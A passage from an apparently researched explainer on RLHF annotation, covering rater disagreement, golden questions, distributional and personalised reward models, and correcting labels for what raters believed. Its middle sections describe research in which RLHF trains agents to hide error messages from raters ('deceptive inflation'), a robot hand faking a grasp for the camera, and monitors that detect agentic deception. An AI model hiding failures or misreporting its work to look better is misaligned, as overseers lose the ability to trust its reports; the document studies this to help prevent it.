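Here, too, different causes can produce the same labels. If raters choose A 65% of the time, they may all be choosing carefully and split 65 to 35. Alternatively, half of the labels may be random and the other half careful choices that favour A 80 to 20.

A company could have an expert check each rater's work, but careful people also disagree with experts. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels to judge one rater reasonably well. They suggest showing her some pairs twice instead. If δ measures how much even careful answers vary, her two answers match with probability

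1/2 + η(1 − δ) / 2

A rater whose answers match 90% of the time could have a commitment of 80% and perfectly stable opinions (δ = 0), or a commitment of 89% and slightly unstable ones (δ = 0.1), so the company has to make an assumption about δ. A major advantage of the test is that unusual values don't lower a rater's score, because it compares her only with herself. For the same reason, it doesn't detect false beliefs, and a diligent rater who is wrong about the Great Wall gets a perfect score.

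Golden questions, which have known answers, compare her with something outside herself. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. One of their models adds a personal factor θ between 0 and 1 to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( θ · [ r(x, A) − r(x, B) ] )

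With a reward gap of 2, a rater with θ = 1 picks the better reply 88% of the time, one with θ = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time, and one with θ = 0 guesses at random. In an experiment with 90 raters, golden questions taken from ordinary preference data separated good raters from poor ones better than items that told raters which option to select.

The word "better" in that formula assumes one reward function for everyone. A rater who likes short replies will look inattentive if the reward function favours long ones. The choice of golden questions raises a similar problem. The researchers propose picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, but that certainty comes partly from earlier raters. If nearly all of them believed the same myth, a pair about it could become a golden question, and the company would withhold bonuses from the few raters who knew the myth was false.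 The researchers suggest that experts review the selection, which would help if the experts checked it against evidence and not only against their own opinions.

### Models that keep the disagreement

Other researchers want reward models to represent disagreement, which standard ones fail to do. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two replies in each pair. The model treated pairs that divided raters almost like pairs they agreed on. The gap averaged 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one reply and some the other, and 1.57 when raters agreed on the better reply. It averaged only 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

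Their alternative gives each reply a distribution of rewards with a mean μ and a variance σ², in place of a single number. The difference between two replies is then also a distribution:

r(A) − r(B) ~ Normal( μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B )

The correlation ρ accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar replies similarly. A difference of less than half a point either way counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 points or more as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of each answer matches its actual share among the raters' answers.

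Suppose A's mean is 0.5 above B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of raters strongly prefer A and almost nobody strongly prefers B. With a standard deviation of 2, 31% strongly prefer A and 16% strongly prefer B. A standard reward model would give the same half-point difference in both cases.

The next test was whether reward models could tell a strongly divisive pair of replies from one on which raters agreed. Standard models succeeded 40 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The new model succeeded 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and was as good as the standard ones at predicting which reply raters preferred. A variant that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The gains are modest and leave many divisive pairs undetected.

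*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) presents an earlier method of this kind. It addresses hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. A rater's identity is hidden context, and so is her belief that the chatbot has a search tool. The method combines the effects of both in a single variance, so a wide spread of scores for "It opened in 1911" may come from different tastes for definite answers or from different beliefs like Ana's and Ben's.

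Personalised reward models add an input for the rater, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u stands for a person or a type of person. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier work on personalised and distributional models relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers chose. A rater simulated to prefer short replies isn't mistaken about anything, so success with such raters doesn't show how the models handle disagreements that come from mistaken beliefs.

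The model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each item a separate true label for each group of raters, and estimates how often each rater departs from their group's label through carelessness. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, older models lost more of the minority's labels as the two groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of raters' competence also correlated better with their true competence in the simulation (0.81, against 0.58 for MACE, an older model).

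Smaller groups need more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy, but when it made up 10%, more than 15 were needed. On real data, NUTMEG's labels helped a classifier predict how groups would judge politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, perhaps because the groups did not differ systematically in what they found offensive.

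The researchers explicitly assume that a rater who tries always gives her group's correct label, which is a problem for separating values from beliefs. If we grouped raters by whether they normally use a chatbot with a search tool, "It opened in 1911" could count as true for one group and not for the other, even though the library has only one opening date.

### Three raters and two questions

Suppose three raters each compare two replies to each of two questions. For the first question, one reply says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and the other says it isn't. For the second, about the gold or silver necklace, one reply is long and the other is short.

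| | Great Wall | Necklace |
|---|---|---|
| Mia prefers | "Not visible" | The long reply |
| Noah prefers | "Not visible" | The long reply |
| Olga prefers | "Visible" | The short reply |
| A one-truth model concludes | Olga is wrong | Olga is wrong |
| A personalised model concludes | Olga likes "visible" | Olga likes short replies |

The one-truth model gets the first column right and the personalised model gets the second. Neither can get both right, because the two columns have the same pattern of labels and the models use only the labels. Suppose a Dawid–Skene model estimates that Mia and Noah are right 80% of the time and Olga 60%. Starting from even odds, it will assign a 91% probability to the wall not being visible, and the same probability to the long reply being correct.

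Now suppose that Mia and Noah believe the myth and Olga doesn't. The one-truth model assigns a 91% probability to the wall being visible. The personalised model represents Mia and Noah as liking that answer, so an assistant trained on their rewards would repeat the myth to them, much as a sycophantic one would. A distributional model at least shows that raters differ, but its average still favours the myth.

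Labels on one kind of question can also distort the results for the other. If most of the data concerns matters of taste and Olga's taste is unusual, a one-truth model will rate her as unreliable and discount her labels about the Moon, even if she is an astronomer.

A developer could use a different kind of model for each kind of question. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, arrange labelling tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end involve things anybody can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, and disagreement there is noise. Tasks at the other end, such as identifying sexist language, draw on people's own experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement. Tasks in between, such as saying what a blurry picture shows, have clear guidelines and some real ambiguity.

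Their scale sorts whole tasks, but raters in RLHF usually give one judgement of a reply that contains both kinds of content. If a rater prefers a pleasantly written biography with a wrong date of birth to a dull, accurate one, she may have missed the error or decided that it didn't matter. Developers can ask about accuracy and style separately, or collect other evidence about the rater.

### Which extra data would settle it

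More labels of the same kind can't separate values from beliefs, but we would learn a lot about Olga's vote for "visible" from three tests.

| Test | If she misclicked | If she believes the myth | If she simply likes the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show her the same pair again | She probably changes her choice | She keeps it | She keeps it |
| Ask her related questions with known answers | She is mostly right | She makes related mistakes | She is mostly right |
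| Show her a reliable source, then the pair | She changes her choice | She changes her choice | She keeps it |

Repeating items adds little to the labeling budget and identifies careless raters fairly quickly. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of her labels, and is otherwise perfectly stable, matches herself 90% of the time, so she has about a 4% chance of matching on all of 30 repeated pairs. But repetition can't distinguish a difference in values from a difference in beliefs.

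Questions with known answers can show how reliable a rater's beliefs are, if someone has checked the answers against a source and the questions cover the same subject as the responses being rated. A rater may know a great deal about medicine but believe several myths about space. A single reliability score would hide this difference, so the developer needs a separate estimate for each topic, with enough questions on each.

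Showing her the facts is the most direct test, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a similar one. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels. They then read and judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if its annotators no longer endorsed any of their explanations for it. In a second round like this, Olga would probably withdraw "visible" after reading that nobody can see the wall from the Moon, but keep her preference for the short reply about necklaces. The method misses mistakes that everyone shares, because nobody writes the explanation that would correct them. An annotator might also give way to the majority without being persuaded.

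Expertise helps only with disagreements about facts. An astronomer can settle the question about the wall, but her preference about the length of a reply has no special authority. If a company replaces ordinary raters with specialists to get more accurate labels, it also replaces the ordinary raters' values with the specialists'.

Having a language model predict where people will disagree would be cheaper. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, on judgments of hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They compared RLHF models with models trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer. On items that had divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the actual split in only 18% of matched comparisons. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.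 But even a perfect forecast of a two-to-one split wouldn't show whether the rater in the minority is mistaken.

### Three psychiatrists

If expertise removed differences in belief, any remaining disagreement among experts would come from their values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides a hard test of this idea. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health, some about suicide. They spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

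Agreement was poor on every factor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters or error. Values below 0.4 usually count as poor. Here they ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly the chatbot states its limits) to 0.295 for active listening, with 0.204 for correctness, defined as agreement with clinical evidence. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicide or self-harm, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

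The scores on boundaries followed a clear pattern. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, Expert C explained that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it recommended professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy.

A difference in strictness like this one would do less harm in RLHF than you might expect from the figures. The intraclass correlation falls when one rater scores everything lower than another, but a preference label records one rater's comparison of two replies, so her strictness cancels out. The three psychiatrists might agree more often on which of two replies is better than on what score each deserves. On boundaries, though, Expert C would call most pairs a tie.

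Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is normative. Expert A put avoiding harm first, Expert B cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and Expert C stressed cultural context. They argue that further discussion could not resolve such differences, and that any agreement it produced might reflect conformity. The dispute over boundaries fits this conclusion well, since both experts could see what each reply said but disagreed about what it ought to say, or perhaps about what the word "boundaries" covers.

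The evidence for a difference in values is weaker for other factors, because beliefs could explain much of the disagreement. The likelihood of harm is a prediction, and agreement on it was among the lowest, at 0.161. Expert B said that raters have to imagine the person who receives the reply, and may each imagine someone different. The researchers acknowledge that the experts' prior views about using AI for mental health affected their ratings, and those views are partly beliefs about what the technology can do.

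The paper also leaves it unclear whether Expert C thought the replies were safe or dangerous. Its methods section makes 5 the best score on every factor, but its results section treats a high harm score as a sign of greater danger. Expert C gave the highest harm scores of the three experts, averaging over 4.7, and so considered the replies either safer or more dangerous than the other two did. The paper presents these scores as evidence of a single coherent outlook, but they support that conclusion only if a high score means danger.

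Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistent their own scores would have been. A follow-up could have them rate some replies twice. It could also give all three the same description of the user, including age, history and sources of support, so that they didn't each imagine a different person. If their scores then converged, much of the original disagreement came from what they assumed about the user.

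Known answers are harder to supply. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and Expert A said that even psychiatrists predict suicide risk correctly only 54% of the time. But some of the claims behind the ratings can be tested. Expert B marked down cold replies because people who receive them may close the chat and not try again, and a trial could measure how often that happens.

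Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical framework before they begin, and that developers keep each rating attached to the framework it came from. This would keep Expert C's standard from being lost in an average, but it would also preserve any factual mistake a framework rests on. If a trial found that people return just as often after a cold reply, Expert B would have reason to rate such replies higher without caring any less about whether patients seek help.

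## Can feedback be corrected for what the rater believed the AI had done?

A developer who learns that Expert B was wrong about cold replies could ask for new ratings. Correcting the old ratings would be cheaper, but the developer would need to know how the belief had affected them. Researchers have studied such corrections mainly for beliefs about what an AI has already done, rather than what it will do next.

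In the best-known example, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

The white lines gave the raters a better view. Another approach would keep the poor view and reinterpret the labels. A rater who approved the hand's movement thought she saw a grasp, so her approval is evidence that she values grasping, not that she values a hand hovering in front of the camera. If the learner credited her approval to the grasp she believed had happened, that approval would not train the hand to hover.

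### What RLHF learns from raters with a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters see only part of an AI's behaviour. Suppose the AI brings about a sequence of states s, which is worth G(s) to the rater. She sees only an observation o, such as a log or a camera image. She knows her view is incomplete, and gives each sequence s′ that could have produced it a probability B(s′ | o). To her, the sequence seems to be worth

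G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

summed over all those sequences. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_obs in place of G. Standard RLHF has no term for B, so with enough labels it learns G_obs and trains the policy to do whatever looks best to her.

In one example, an agent installs CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards, and the rater reads the log. The agent can install it normally, install it with a setting that hides error messages, or skip it. A successful install leaves a message in the log and a normal failure leaves an error, but a hidden failure and a skipped install both leave nothing.

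Suppose the install works half the time. A success is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2, and skipping 0. The rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure only 10% of the time, so she expects it to be worth −0.2.

| What the agent does | Actual average worth | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.9 |
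| Skips the install | 0 | −0.2 |

Standard RLHF will teach this agent to hide its errors. It would teach the agent to install normally only if the rater believed that silence meant a hidden failure more than half the time. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version, and the agents they trained on simulated choices switched behavior at exactly the predicted threshold.

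### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater overestimates the agent by 0.9 on average when the agent hides errors, and not at all when it installs normally. Lang and colleagues say a policy shows **deceptive inflation** if raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy and it also looks better to them than the best policy does. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive, so training that makes wrong answers more convincing can count as deceptive inflation, whatever the model represents about its raters.

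**Overjustification** is the opposite problem. A policy shows it if it achieves less than the best policy would, but raters underestimate it less than they would underestimate the best one. In another example, an agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and by default the log stays silent when the install succeeds. Suppose a silent success is worth 1, and a success with a long log is worth 0.8 because the rater dislikes long logs. If she thinks silence means success only 10% of the time, and otherwise that the agent did nothing, she values a silent success at 0.1. The agent therefore learns to write the long log. She now knows what it did, but she would have been better off with the silent install. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan.

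"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the policy RLHF produces is not the best one, and the best one does not look best to the rater, then the rater must overestimate the RLHF policy more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals how good the policy looks minus how good it is. This difference is larger for the RLHF policy because it looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same rater choices.

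The problem would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaves, because she could then judge its average result without reading the log. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

### Correcting for known beliefs

If the learner knows B, it can look for values that explain the rater's choices given what she believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the software examples. They simulated the raters and gave the learner the raters' beliefs and exact choice probabilities.

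| Package | What the rater thinks a silent log means | Standard RLHF taught the agent to | Belief-aware learning taught it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Hidden failure 50%, skipped 50% | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA | Hidden failure 90%, skipped 10% | Install normally | Skip the install (best) |
| NumPy | Quiet success 90%, skipped 10% | Skip the install | Install quietly (best) |
| NumPy | Quiet success 10%, skipped 90% | Install with a long log | Install quietly (best) |

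Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. In the third row, the rater gave the agent so much credit for silence that standard RLHF trained it to do nothing.

The failure in the first row shows that knowing the rater's beliefs may not be enough. A successful CUDA install produces the same log whether or not the agent has chosen to hide errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks they are equally likely and the average is 2, a success with errors hidden could be worth 5 and a normal success −1. A learner that settles on those values will hide errors, even though it has her beliefs right. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. They also give an example in which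 some of the values that fit the rater's choices lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF.

### Features and one set of values

Lang and colleagues suggested modelling what raters believe about the features that matter to them, because real raters don't assign a probability to every possible state of a computer. Lang and Forré developed this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully judge.

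In their model, everything the AI might do has a list of feature strengths. For an answer, these could be how correct it is and how polished. The true strengths, λ, describe what the AI did, and the believed strengths, ε, describe what the rater thinks it did. Her values, v, give the worth of each feature. Then

true worth = λ · v

rating = ε · v

where the dot means multiplying each strength by its worth and adding up the results. The same v appears in both lines, so a learner can estimate v from her ratings and her beliefs, then apply it to the true strengths.

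The inference can still leave several answers open. Let Λ be the table of true strengths, with one row for each thing the AI might do, and E the matching table of believed strengths. Let V be the set of values that the developer considers possible, which in this model is a linear space. The remaining ambiguity is

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Here ker E, the kernel of E, contains every change to v that leaves all the ratings the same. Intersecting it with V keeps only the changes the developer considers possible, and applying Λ gives their effect on the true worths.

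The proof is short. If two sets of values v and v′ both fit the ratings, then Ev = Ev′, so E(v − v′) = 0 and v − v′ lies in ker E ∩ V. The true worths they imply differ by Λ(v − v′), which is therefore part of the ambiguity. Conversely, adding any member of ker E ∩ V to v gives another set of values that fits the ratings.

The ambiguity disappears exactly when every possible change that preserves the ratings also preserves the true values. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it meets this condition.

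### Correctness and polish

Suppose a rater cares about correctness and polish, each with a strength of 0 or 1. She can't check polished answers and assumes they are all correct. She rates a polished answer 1.0.

We learn from this only that correctness and polish are together worth 1.0. Correctness could be worth 0.9 and polish 0.1, or correctness 0.2 and polish 0.8. Every polished answer has the row (1, 1) in E, so adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the rater's values leaves her ratings unchanged. The worth of a polished correct answer doesn't change either. But a polished wrong answer has true strengths of (0, 1), so it is worth only what polish is worth, which could be 0.1, 0.8 or any other number.

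If she also checks a plain answer, finds it correct and rates it 0.9, then correctness must be worth 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for polish.

| Answer | True strengths | Believed strengths | Her rating | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Polished and wrong | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Plain and correct | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A standard reward model would score the polished wrong answer at 1.0, above the plain correct one. The correction reverses their order. Lang and Forré use a similar example in which the rater misses a vulnerability.

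The problem is a little harder with preference labels than with ratings. Comparing the polished answer with the plain correct one shows that polish is worth 0.1, but correctness cancels out because the rater believes both answers are correct. The developer also needs her to compare the plain correct answer with a plain answer that she can see is wrong. She should prefer the correct one about 71% of the time.

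The ambiguity can disappear even if the rater's values remain uncertain. If every polished answer is long and every plain one is short, we can't tell from her ratings whether the extra 0.1 is for polish or for length, but we can still tell how much each of these answers is worth to her. The ambiguity returns when the AI starts to write long, plain answers.

A developer could also remove the ambiguity by assumption, restricting V to values that give polish no worth. The first rating alone would then imply that correctness is worth 1.0 and a polished wrong answer 0. That is slightly wrong for this rater, and the developer could never detect the error from her ratings of polished answers.

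### How disagreement can help

Differences between raters' beliefs can do the same work as the plain answer. Ana thought that 1911 was 95% likely to be the right year, and Ben thought 40%. If we take "right date" and "wrong date" as the features, "It opened in 1911" has believed strengths of (0.95, 0.05) for Ana and (0.40, 0.60) for Ben. With t for the worth of a right date and f for a wrong one, their scores give two equations:

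0.95t + 0.05f = 0.85

0.40t + 0.60f = −0.80

The only solution is t = 1 and f = −2, the raters' actual values. Pooling their labels hid those values, but a learner that knows both beliefs can recover the values from the disagreement. Dandekar and colleagues mention a related result by Chan and colleagues, that people's irrationality can help a learner infer their rewards if the learner models it correctly.

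The calculation assumes that Ana and Ben want the same things. If they each had their own t and f, there would be four unknowns and only two equations.

The correction also requires knowledge that the raters lacked. The learner has to know that a polished wrong answer is wrong to give it 0.1. A developer with an answer key could show it to the rater. Belief models would be more useful when the learner has information that is hard to pass on, such as details in a log thousands of lines long.

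### Belief models that cover the true one

Nobody can list every feature that a rater cares about, let alone her exact belief about each. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. Write the developer's model as Λ̂, Ê and V̂. It covers the rater's true model if, for every set of values v that she might have, it contains some v̂ that gives the same true worths and the same ratings:

Λ̂v̂ = Λv and Êv̂ = Ev

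The features in the developer's model need not be ones she would name. Her idea of correctness might correspond to a weighted mixture of a hundred numbers inside a language model.

If a covering model is also complete, it gives the right worths. Suppose the learner finds some values ŵ that reproduce the rater's ratings. Because the learner's model covers the rater's, it also contains a v̂ that reproduces both her ratings and the true worths. Since ŵ and v̂ give the same ratings, completeness means they also give the same worths. The learner therefore gets the true worths from ŵ without having to identify v̂.

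Adding features makes covering more likely, since some combination is more likely to match what the rater cares about, but it makes completeness harder to achieve. More features create more ways to change the values without changing the ratings, so the developer needs more varied examples to rule them out.

### Building a belief model from a language model

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Such a model represents whatever it reads as a long list of numbers. If those numbers include the things that people care about, they could serve as feature strengths. For the library question, the method might work as follows:

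1. The model reads the reply together with the search log, which gives the true strengths.
2. A version adapted to mimic the rater reads only what she saw, which gives the believed strengths.
3. The learner finds weights that turn the believed strengths into her ratings.
4. It applies the same weights to the true strengths to get corrected scores.

If the adapted version represents Ana's belief that the chatbot ran a search, the learner can attribute her approval to the date being backed by a search. The full version represents that no search took place, so the corrected score is lower.

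The weights carry over only if each number measures the same thing in both versions. If one number tracks correctness in the full version, but adapting the model makes it track fluency, a weight learned from the adapted version would reward the wrong feature.

Language models can work out what someone with a limited view would believe, at least in simple stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested this with a character who sees only one of two painters at work. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, some because they tended to pick the colour mentioned last. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task whichever painter acted last, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

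Those beliefs follow correctly from what the character saw. A rater's belief that polished answers are correct doesn't follow from what she saw, so a model of raters has to reproduce their mistaken inferences as well as their point of view. This could be difficult for a capable model in the cases that matter, where it correctly identifies the answer as wrong and the rater doesn't.

### Linear values, known features and stable beliefs

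The correction assumes that an answer's value is a weighted sum of its features. In the example, polish adds 0.1 whether or not the answer is correct. But polish may make a wrong answer worse, because it makes the error more convincing. Even if the rater would value a polished wrong answer at −1, the linear model still gives it 0.1.

The developer can add a third feature, "polished and wrong", to allow for this. But the rater believes every polished answer is correct, so the believed strength of this feature is always 0. How much she values it therefore never affects her ratings, and the ambiguity returns. To resolve it, the developer must either assume how much she values the feature or show her some polished answers that she knows are wrong.

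Leaving a feature off the list causes a similar problem. Suppose the rater also likes answers that cite a source, and most of the polished answers do. A model that includes only correctness and polish will attribute the rater's preference for citations to polish, and will then overvalue polished answers that cite nothing.

Raters' beliefs also change while they work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* argues that people are probably still learning while researchers collect the data. Suppose the rater discovers after a week that only half of the polished answers are correct. She should now rate them at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.55. If the belief model still assumes that she takes them all to be correct, fitting it to her new ratings will give polish a worth of −0.35. That would imply she has come to dislike good writing, when only her opinion of the AI has changed.

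Training can also change raters' beliefs. Each round produces a policy with a different style and mistakes, so a belief model fitted to raters of the last policy may be wrong about raters of the next one. The developer would have to measure the beliefs again in every round, which removes some of the saving.

### Experiments since 2025

Lang and Forré call their foundation-model proposal preliminary, and no published experiment appears to have used it to correct real raters' labels. Related work has used other methods.

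*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures belief misalignment, which is how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation, alongside counts of falsehoods and ratings of deception. It then uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to make models less deceptive. This shows that researchers can use a model of someone's beliefs in training, but the paper uses it to change how the AI speaks, not to infer values from ratings.

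In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks because someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand. They train a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did and report any deception. A verifier checks each report, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms the deception. In their role-playing tests, this method was 26% better at reducing deception than the strongest of the reinforcement learning and monitoring methods they compared it with.

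The objection is fair for models like the one in the CUDA example, where somebody has to write down every state the rater might imagine. Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a trained model, partly to avoid that work, and the comparison doesn't test whether this would succeed. An advantage of the monitor is that using it doesn't require knowing what the rater believed. But its reports help only if the verifier is usually right about them, and removing deception doesn't show whether the rater cares more about correctness or polish.

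### When the belief model is wrong

Collecting more labels can't correct a wrong model of what the rater believed. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) prove a bound on the error in a learned reward when the learner has to estimate a hidden state. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Another part comes from the learner's inaccurate model of how the hidden state changes and what it reveals, and more comparisons don't reduce it. The theorem concerns the learner's beliefs, not the rater's, but in the example of correctness and polish, a wrong assumption about the rater would persist in the same way.

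Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values. That limit depends on how close the problem is to being ambiguous, and it can be large. Ana and Ben's equations show why. Suppose the learner thinks Ana's belief is 93% when it is actually 95%. The last row replaces Ben with a rater who shares his values but is 90% sure of the date.

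| Actual beliefs of the two raters | Assumed belief for Ana | Inferred worth of a right date | Inferred worth of a wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 40% | 95% | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| 95% and 40% | 93% | 1.07 | −2.05 |
| 95% and 90% | 93% | 1.20 | −3.80 |

An error of two percentage points hardly matters when the raters' beliefs are far apart, but it nearly doubles the apparent penalty for a wrong date when they are close together. A policy trained on the last row would state a year only if it had at least a 76% chance of being right, although both raters would accept 67%. Developers who plan to correct for beliefs should therefore look for raters and examples that give a wide range of beliefs, whereas ordinary practice tries to make raters agree.

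A developer with a wrong model of what a rater believed can also overrule her when she made no mistake. Suppose she notices that a polished answer gets a minor date wrong, decides that this doesn't matter, and rates the answer 1.0. A developer who assumes she missed the error will reduce the score to 0.1. The developer has then replaced her judgement with their own and presented the result as what she really wanted.

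Developers can catch such cases by telling raters about the errors in a small sample of answers and asking for new ratings. If this rater still rates the answer close to 1.0, rather than the 0.1 the belief model predicts, the model is wrong about her and her original rating should stand.

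## Does asking raters separate questions keep beliefs and values apart?

A developer who tells raters about an error and asks them to rate again wants to learn whether they missed the error or didn't mind it. It would be simpler to ask raters at the start whether the answer is right and, separately, what they would want if it were right. Developers have collected such decomposed labels since at least 2022, although usually for other reasons, such as stopping reward models from favouring long replies.

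### Three jobs a rater can have

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers should first decide what a rater's judgement is for. Raters may **extend** the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review, and the designers can then overrule any label they disagree with. Raters may give **evidence** about something the designers don't know, either a fact or what a community thinks. Or they may have **authority**, like a small legislature that represents the public, so their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct.

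| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' labels or with each other | One verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement with each other | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement | The share who give each answer |
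| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is an example of extension, because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Anthropic's early work was closer to evidence, since raters mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups of people decide and in what proportions.

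Mixing these roles causes problems. If raters are supposed to represent the public, dismissing those who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. A rater told to ensure that replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, her own standards or her community's, so different raters will probably answer different questions.

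Coyne therefore advises developers to split annotation into dimensions and give each one its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. He would treat the accuracy of a drug dose as a matter of evidence, and the chatbot's tone as mostly for the designers to decide. He considers whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election a matter for authority, even though there is a fact about who won.

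### Why a fact and a taste need different raters

Suppose a developer asks 11 people whether the library opened in 1911. If each has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 92% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for majority votes on facts. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 25% of the time. Adding raters helps only when they know the subject or can look it up.

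Suppose the developer asks the same people whether they prefer a long reply or a short one, and six choose the short one. The other five haven't made a mistake, so recording only "short" would discard information about what people want. The developer should record the split and recruit people who resemble the chatbot's users.

Coyne's checks for factual questions should include an answer key, because raters who share a myth will all give the same wrong answer. He associates answer keys with extension, since designers usually write them, but a key copied from the library's records would also suit a question of fact.

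Raters' beliefs about what the chatbot can do don't fit any of the three roles. The developer already knows whether the chatbot had a search tool, so it doesn't need raters' answers as evidence about that. Asking is useful because a rater's answer helps explain her other labels.

### From separate scores back to one reward

Training needs a single number for each reply, so developers who ask raters separate questions have to combine the answers. For Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, raters judged whether replies broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". DeepMind trained one reward model on these judgements and another on ordinary preferences, then used both to train Sparrow.

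For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A reply therefore could not make up for being unsafe by being very helpful. But helpfulness was still a single judgement.

The HelpSteer datasets from Nvidia split helpfulness itself. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, as well as overall helpfulness, on 37,000 samples. They wanted to stop models from learning accidental patterns, such as a preference for long but unhelpful replies. For the next version, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had raters score each reply from 0 to 4 on the same five scales, and trained a reward model to predict all five scores. To train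 a chatbot, they combined three of them:

goodness = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

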